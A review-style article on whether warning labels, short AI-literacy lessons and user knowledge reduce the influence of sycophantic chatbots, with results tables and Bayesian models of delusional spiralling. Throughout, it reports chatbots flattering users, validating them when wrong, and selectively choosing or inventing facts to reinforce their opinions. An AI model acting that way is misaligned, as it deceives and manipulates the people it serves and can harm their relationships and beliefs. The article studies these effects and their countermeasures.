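| Basic | "This chatbot is AI, not human." |
| Sycophancy | A statement that the chatbot is AI, then: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." |
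| Impact | The sycophancy label, then a sentence on proven harm to people's social relationships and well-being |

After the conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they had been in the right. They also said how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The next table shows the difference between each label and no label, in standard deviations.

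| Measure | Basic | Sycophancy | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No significant difference | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No significant difference | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No significant difference | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | No significant difference | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of its responses | No significant difference | No significant difference | −0.14 |
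| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The basic label had no detectable effect, presumably because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. The two fuller labels made people trust the chatbot less, especially its morals, and made them less inclined to return. But those people felt just as well understood, and were about as sure of their own conduct, as people who had seen no warning.

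The last two rows don't prove that the labels were useless. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the confidence interval ruled out a benefit larger than 0.15, because they considered smaller effects too small to matter. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals include reductions of up to 0.19 with the sycophancy label and 0.20 with the impact label, so that test was inconclusive. The result for repair was clearer with the impact label, which could have raised people's intentions to make repairs by 0.09 at most.

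The labels reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 and self-belief by 0.09, a small difference, although only the first reduction is significant. The case that they changed evaluations of the chatbot more than its influence rests more on how these effects compare with those of sycophancy itself. In the earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which people discussed their own quarrels, a sycophantic chatbot raised trust in its integrity by 0.45 points compared with a critical one, and people's belief that they were in the right by 1.03 points. If ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the labels removed roughly half of the extra trust but only about an eighth of the extra self-belief. This is a rough estimate, since the standard deviation is assumed and the scales were not identical.

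Nobody in the label experiment used an impartial chatbot, so the results can't show whether warned users trusted their chatbot less than they would have trusted one that had never taken their side. The drop in trust may therefore reflect discounting, an ingratiation penalty or both. The labels also described what the chatbot might do but not why, so a user who read that it might validate her when she was wrong could still attribute this to kindness, caution or a sales strategy.

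Lawmakers are considering such labels, especially to protect minors. Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, on features of AI companions that are unsafe for minors. They say recent proposals focus on disclosing that a chatbot is AI, which was the label that had no detectable effect. They worry that with the fuller labels, users may feel protected when they are not.

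### Warnings in political discussion

Marvel and Ju studied political conversations in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026) and, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that a sycophantic chatbot produces. If so, labels have limits in political conversations as well as in quarrels, where people have their self-respect to defend.

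A warning about a different kind of bias has worked better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 tried, over three rounds, to talk each of 2,144 Americans out of a view they held that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party's sources. A stronger version of the warning also mentioned the possible political affiliations of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and included a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

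Participants without a warning moved 1.20 points toward the economists' position on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who read the short warning moved 0.93 points, and those who read the strong one moved 0.86. The warnings thus reduced the chatbot's influence by 23 and 28 per cent respectively. The share who gave up their original view entirely fell from 34.4 per cent without a warning to 22.1 per cent with the strong one. Warned participants also rated the chatbot as less persuasive and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

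One reason may be that this chatbot argued against its users. Someone who wants to keep her opinion will welcome news that the other side is biased. When a chatbot agrees with her, she has nothing to argue against, and a sycophancy label gives her a reason to doubt a verdict she likes. The transcripts support this reading. DiGiuseppe and Robison expected that warned participants might stop making an effort or dismiss the arguments, but they saw little sign of either. People who read the strong warning wrote more and argued more.

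The political warning also told people that an opponent was trying to win them over, a motive they recognise and resent. "It may agree with and validate you" is milder, and many people would not see it as an accusation at all. Even so, more than 70 per cent of the chatbot's influence survived the strong political warning.

### Short lessons about how chatbots work

A lesson can tell users more about a chatbot than a banner can. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave Estonian students in their last year of school a text about ChatGPT. It described ChatGPT as a statistical model that predicts the next piece of text, listed its main limitations and risks, with screenshots of errors, and gave advice on using it. A control group read only a short general introduction. The students then attempted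 eight mathematics puzzles, each with a ChatGPT recommendation that they could accept or reject. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

Students who had read the lesson accepted 48.7 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9 per cent in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8 per cent of the correct ones, compared with 19.1 per cent in the control group, a statistically significant difference. The lesson may have made them warier without helping them tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

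Only 36 students took part, so the experiment could have missed a useful reduction in errors. Those who read the text spent just over four minutes on it on average. Afterwards they felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations.

A longer course, a two-hour workshop, gave more encouraging results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), summarised in AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, compared 76 middle-school pupils who attended the workshop with 40 who did not. All of them then worked through science tasks with an AI tool. The trained pupils more often asked follow-up questions to improve a poor response (59 per cent against 28 per cent) and judged more accurately whether responses were correct.

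The workshop covered why language models fail, including sycophancy, and taught a few habits such as adding context to a question. The pupils may have benefited more from the habits than from knowing about sycophancy. A science question also has a correct answer that a follow-up question can help to find. If someone asks whether he was wrong to miss his sister's wedding, a chatbot that takes his side can answer each follow-up question with another reason why he was right.

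### A rational user who doesn't know

People may fail to benefit from a warning because they reason badly, or because the warning is less useful than it seems. Models of users who follow Bayes' rule perfectly help separate these two explanations. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) considered a user who is trying to discover a rule and doesn't know that the chatbot chooses its examples to suit her guess.

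Suppose a user is trying to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, and she thinks it equally likely to be "even numbers" or "even numbers that go up by two". She tells the chatbot that she favours the second, and it gives her 8-10-12 as an example. She assumes that it picked the example at random from sets that fit the true rule. Under the narrow rule, such an example would always go up by two, but under the broad rule it would do so perhaps one time in twenty. She therefore multiplies the odds of the narrow rule by 20, and her confidence in it rises from 0.5 to 0.95. But the chatbot chose 8-10-12 to illustrate her guess and would have done so whichever rule was true, so her confidence should have stayed at 0.5.

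Batista and Griffiths show that users who reason like this make no progress on average. Write p(h) for a user's belief in a rule h before the example, d for the example, and g for any rule she might have guessed. She picks the guess she reports in proportion to her beliefs. Her belief in h after the example, averaged over the examples she might receive, is

Σ over d of [p(d | h) p(h) / Σ over g of p(d | g) p(g)] × [Σ over g of p(d | g) p(g)] = p(h)

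The first bracket is Bayes' rule, and the second is the probability that the chatbot produces d when it works from her guess. The second bracket equals the denominator of the first, so they cancel. The probabilities of all examples under h add up to 1, which leaves the belief she started with. Each user nevertheless becomes more certain of whatever she guessed.

The researchers tested the prediction on 557 people who played a version of this game with GPT-5.1. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants proposed a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples, all of which were meant to fit the true rule.

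| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on the choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot affected people much as one instructed to confirm their guesses did. Random examples helped most, because they soon broke whatever pattern a participant had in mind. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between people shown examples that contradicted their guesses and those shown examples that confirmed them. When the examples were random, 16.1 per cent of people left before the final rating, compared with 1.8 per cent when the examples confirmed their guesses, so the large fall in confidence may be somewhat inexact.

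The users in the model reason correctly from a false belief about where the examples come from. A user who knew that the chatbot always built its examples from her guess would see that 8-10-12 was equally likely under either rule, and her confidence in her guess would stay at 0.5. In principle, knowing this should remove the false confidence, though it wouldn't help her find the rule. Batista and Griffiths did not include participants who knew how the chatbot chose its examples.

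### A rational user who does know

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated that case. Their user is undecided about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each of which has a three-in-five chance of supporting the true answer. If it responds impartially, it reports one of them at random. If it responds sycophantically, it makes whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make the claim up. She then updates her belief before the next round.

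The rate of sycophancy is the probability that the chatbot responds sycophantically in any given round. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user ever became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer.

When a user assumed that the chatbot was impartial, spirals were very rare if it never responded sycophantically. They became more common as the rate of sycophantic responses rose, and occurred in half of all conversations when every response was sycophantic. At that rate the chatbot's claims have no connection with the truth, so the user ends up convinced of whichever opinion she voiced first.

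An informed user starts by treating every rate of sycophancy as equally likely, then revises her estimate of that rate, along with her opinion, after each reply. She does far better than an uninformed user. If the chatbot is nearly always sycophantic, she notices how often its claims match what she has just said, stops giving them weight and stays undecided. If it is usually impartial, she learns the truth. But at rates from 10 to 50 per cent, the chatbot is honest often enough for her to keep listening, and she still falls into spirals significantly more often than she would with an impartial chatbot.

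Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts helped a naive user but didn't eliminate spirals, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to mention. With an informed user, the truthful chatbot was more effective at causing spirals than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected facts leave fewer statistical signs of flattery than invented ones. This matters for chatbots that cite real sources but choose them to please the user.

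They compare the result to Bayesian persuasion, a theory by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In the economists' example, a prosecutor influences a judge who knows exactly what he is doing. Suppose that three in ten defendants are guilty, and that the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict three in ten. The prosecutor instead designs one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Six in ten defendants then look guilty, and half of them are. The judge still convicts all of these defendants, because each is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

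Knowing that the chatbot may be sycophantic still helps the simulated user a great deal. If her picture of the chatbot is accurate, she can be 99 per cent sure of a falsehood only about once for every 99 times she is that sure of a truth. Averaged over the rates of sycophancy she considered possible, at most about one informed user in a hundred can ever become that sure of the false answer, compared with half of naive users in the worst case. Chandra and colleagues call the remaining increases small, but point out that even a small increase affects many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

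Real users have less evidence of whether a chatbot is flattering them than the simulated user, who voices both opinions during a conversation and so can see the chatbot support each. A man who has quarrelled with his sister, for example, argues his own side for all eight turns. A label can warn him that the chatbot may be flattering him, but he cannot check this from his conversation.

Suspicion can also come too late or make too little difference. Chandra and colleagues cite two men who developed elaborate false beliefs through conversations with chatbots. Eugene Torres came to think that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but their false beliefs continued to deepen. Two extreme cases can't show how often this happens, but they show that people can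 know about a chatbot's sycophancy and still hold the beliefs it encouraged.

### Why influence survives a lower opinion

People can also rate a chatbot lower and still be influenced by it more. Naveed and Fain found that participants gave the "objective" chatbot in their study the lowest ratings for trust, respect and satisfaction. Yet it moved participants' opinions 0.36 points further against the policy statements they had discussed than the baseline chatbot did. This can happen because people follow an adviser for reasons other than their opinion of it, and several such reasons are possible.

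Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes users' considered judgment of a chatbot, while the chatbot influences them through their feelings. This resembles Chan and Sengupta's explanation for obviously insincere flattery in the store leaflet, and it fits the finding that labels did not reduce the feeling of being understood. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues offers some support. Users of a sycophantic chatbot came closer to preferring it over friends and family as a source of advice. In a mediation analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59 per cent of that shift, and greater certainty did not account for it. But that study concerned where people go for advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on how sycophantic advice affects people's view of a quarrel, a warm, human-like style was no more influential than a machine-like one, which counts against a purely emotional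 explanation.

Another possibility is that users adopt the chatbot's arguments. A biased adviser can still make a good point. A woman who learns that her chatbot tends to agree with her still knows that her friend arrived an hour late, but she lacks the friend's side of the story. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on political topics. The third experiment separated the one-sided presentation of facts from the validation of the user. Adding a warning to a design like that would show whether warnings fail to counter the one-sided facts, the validation or both.

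Even if a warning leads a user to discount a chatbot's replies completely, she only returns to the opinion she held before the conversation, and most people who describe a quarrel already think they were mostly in the right. The experiment on labels measured users' belief that they were in the right only after the chat. The large effects that Cheng and colleagues found may also come partly from the critical replies in their comparison. If so, no label could produce the same change, because a label doesn't criticize what the user did.

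People may believe the warning but think it applies to others. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the third-person effect, the tendency to accept that a bias affects other people while doubting that it affects oneself. Their label was generic, so a reader could agree that chatbots flatter people who are in the wrong without believing that she is in the wrong herself.

Finally, they suggest that labels give users a false sense of understanding the system, which makes them rely on it more. They cite Puppart and Aru in support, but the results from the Estonian students don't support this. Those who had read the lesson felt better informed and accepted the chatbot's recommendations less often.

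These explanations are compatible with each other, but they predict different results in experiments that nobody seems to have run with a warning.

| Explanation | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings carry the influence | Whether the chatbot's replies make users feel understood, with the same arguments in each version | Influence falls when the feeling does, with or without a label |
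| Arguments carry the influence | Whether the chatbot gives reasons or only approval | A label reduces the influence of bare approval but not of reasons |
| The label only restores the earlier opinion | Whether people talk to a chatbot at all, with beliefs measured before and after | Warned users end where they began |
| The warning seems to be about others | Whether it describes chatbots in general or shows this one agreeing with the user's opponent | The specific demonstration reduces influence and the general warning does not |

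The topic of conversation also matters, because a warning can't reduce influence that the chatbot doesn't have. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared a baseline chatbot with a more sycophantic version on a range of decisions and estimated a difference in polarisation close to zero (−0.004). A test of warning labels on such decisions could find little influence among warned users even if the labels had no effect.

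### The experiment that is missing

No experiment appears to have explained approval training to users and then measured both their opinion of the chatbot and its influence on them. The school workshop came closest, but it presented sycophancy as one of several reasons why language models fail and tested pupils on science. The labels mentioned agreement but not its cause. No study seems to have asked users repeatedly over weeks whether they suspected a chatbot of flattering them. In the three-week study, participants reported after each session how well understood they felt, and at the end rated how much the chatbot had validated or challenged them.

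An experiment to fill the gap would need two chatbots with the same tone, one sycophantic and one impartial. Some users of each would read nothing beforehand. Others would read a short explanation of how chatbots are trained on human approval, including that raters may have preferred answers that agreed with them. Users can interpret this as pressure or as ingratiation, so the explanation should have two versions. One would present the agreement as an unintended side effect, and the other would add that the company gains when customers come back.

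If users merely discount the agreement, their liking for the sycophantic chatbot should fall to about the level of the impartial one, or stay slightly above it. A fall below that level would be an ingratiation penalty, which should be larger when the explanation mentions the company's gain. If the explanation makes people distrust everything a chatbot tells them, as may have happened with the Estonian students who rejected correct answers, ratings of the impartial chatbot should fall too.

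The researchers would also have to ask users why they think the chatbot agreed with them. An open question is better than a list of motives, which could suggest motives users hadn't considered, though even an open question may make them suspicious. Asking only a random half of users would show how much the question itself affects them. The useful measures of influence are the user's belief before and after the conversation and what he does later, such as whether he has called his sister two weeks after the chat.

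Researchers could test whether users still think of the explanation after the first few days by repeating the conversations over several weeks and asking a different random group about the chatbot's motives each time. The store leaflet experiments suggest they won't, because people's objections to the flattery had lost their force after three days. A reminder before some of the later sessions would show whether users had forgotten the explanation or didn't care about it.

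Such an experiment would need about 5,600 people, even with only two chatbots and one version of the explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues planned for 700 people per group to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between a label and no label. Testing whether an explanation lowers trust in the sycophantic chatbot more than in the impartial one requires comparing two differences. Detecting a gap of 0.15 standard deviations between them takes about twice as many people in each of the four groups.

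Another group could learn by experience. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that experiencing an AI system's failures protects people better than hearing about them. It draws on William McGuire's inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to a weak form of an argument helps people resist a stronger one. The paper's author says the application to AI is untested. Exposure to sycophancy is easy to arrange. Before discussing his own quarrel, a user would describe someone else's from one side, then from the other in a new conversation, and read the chatbot's support for both.
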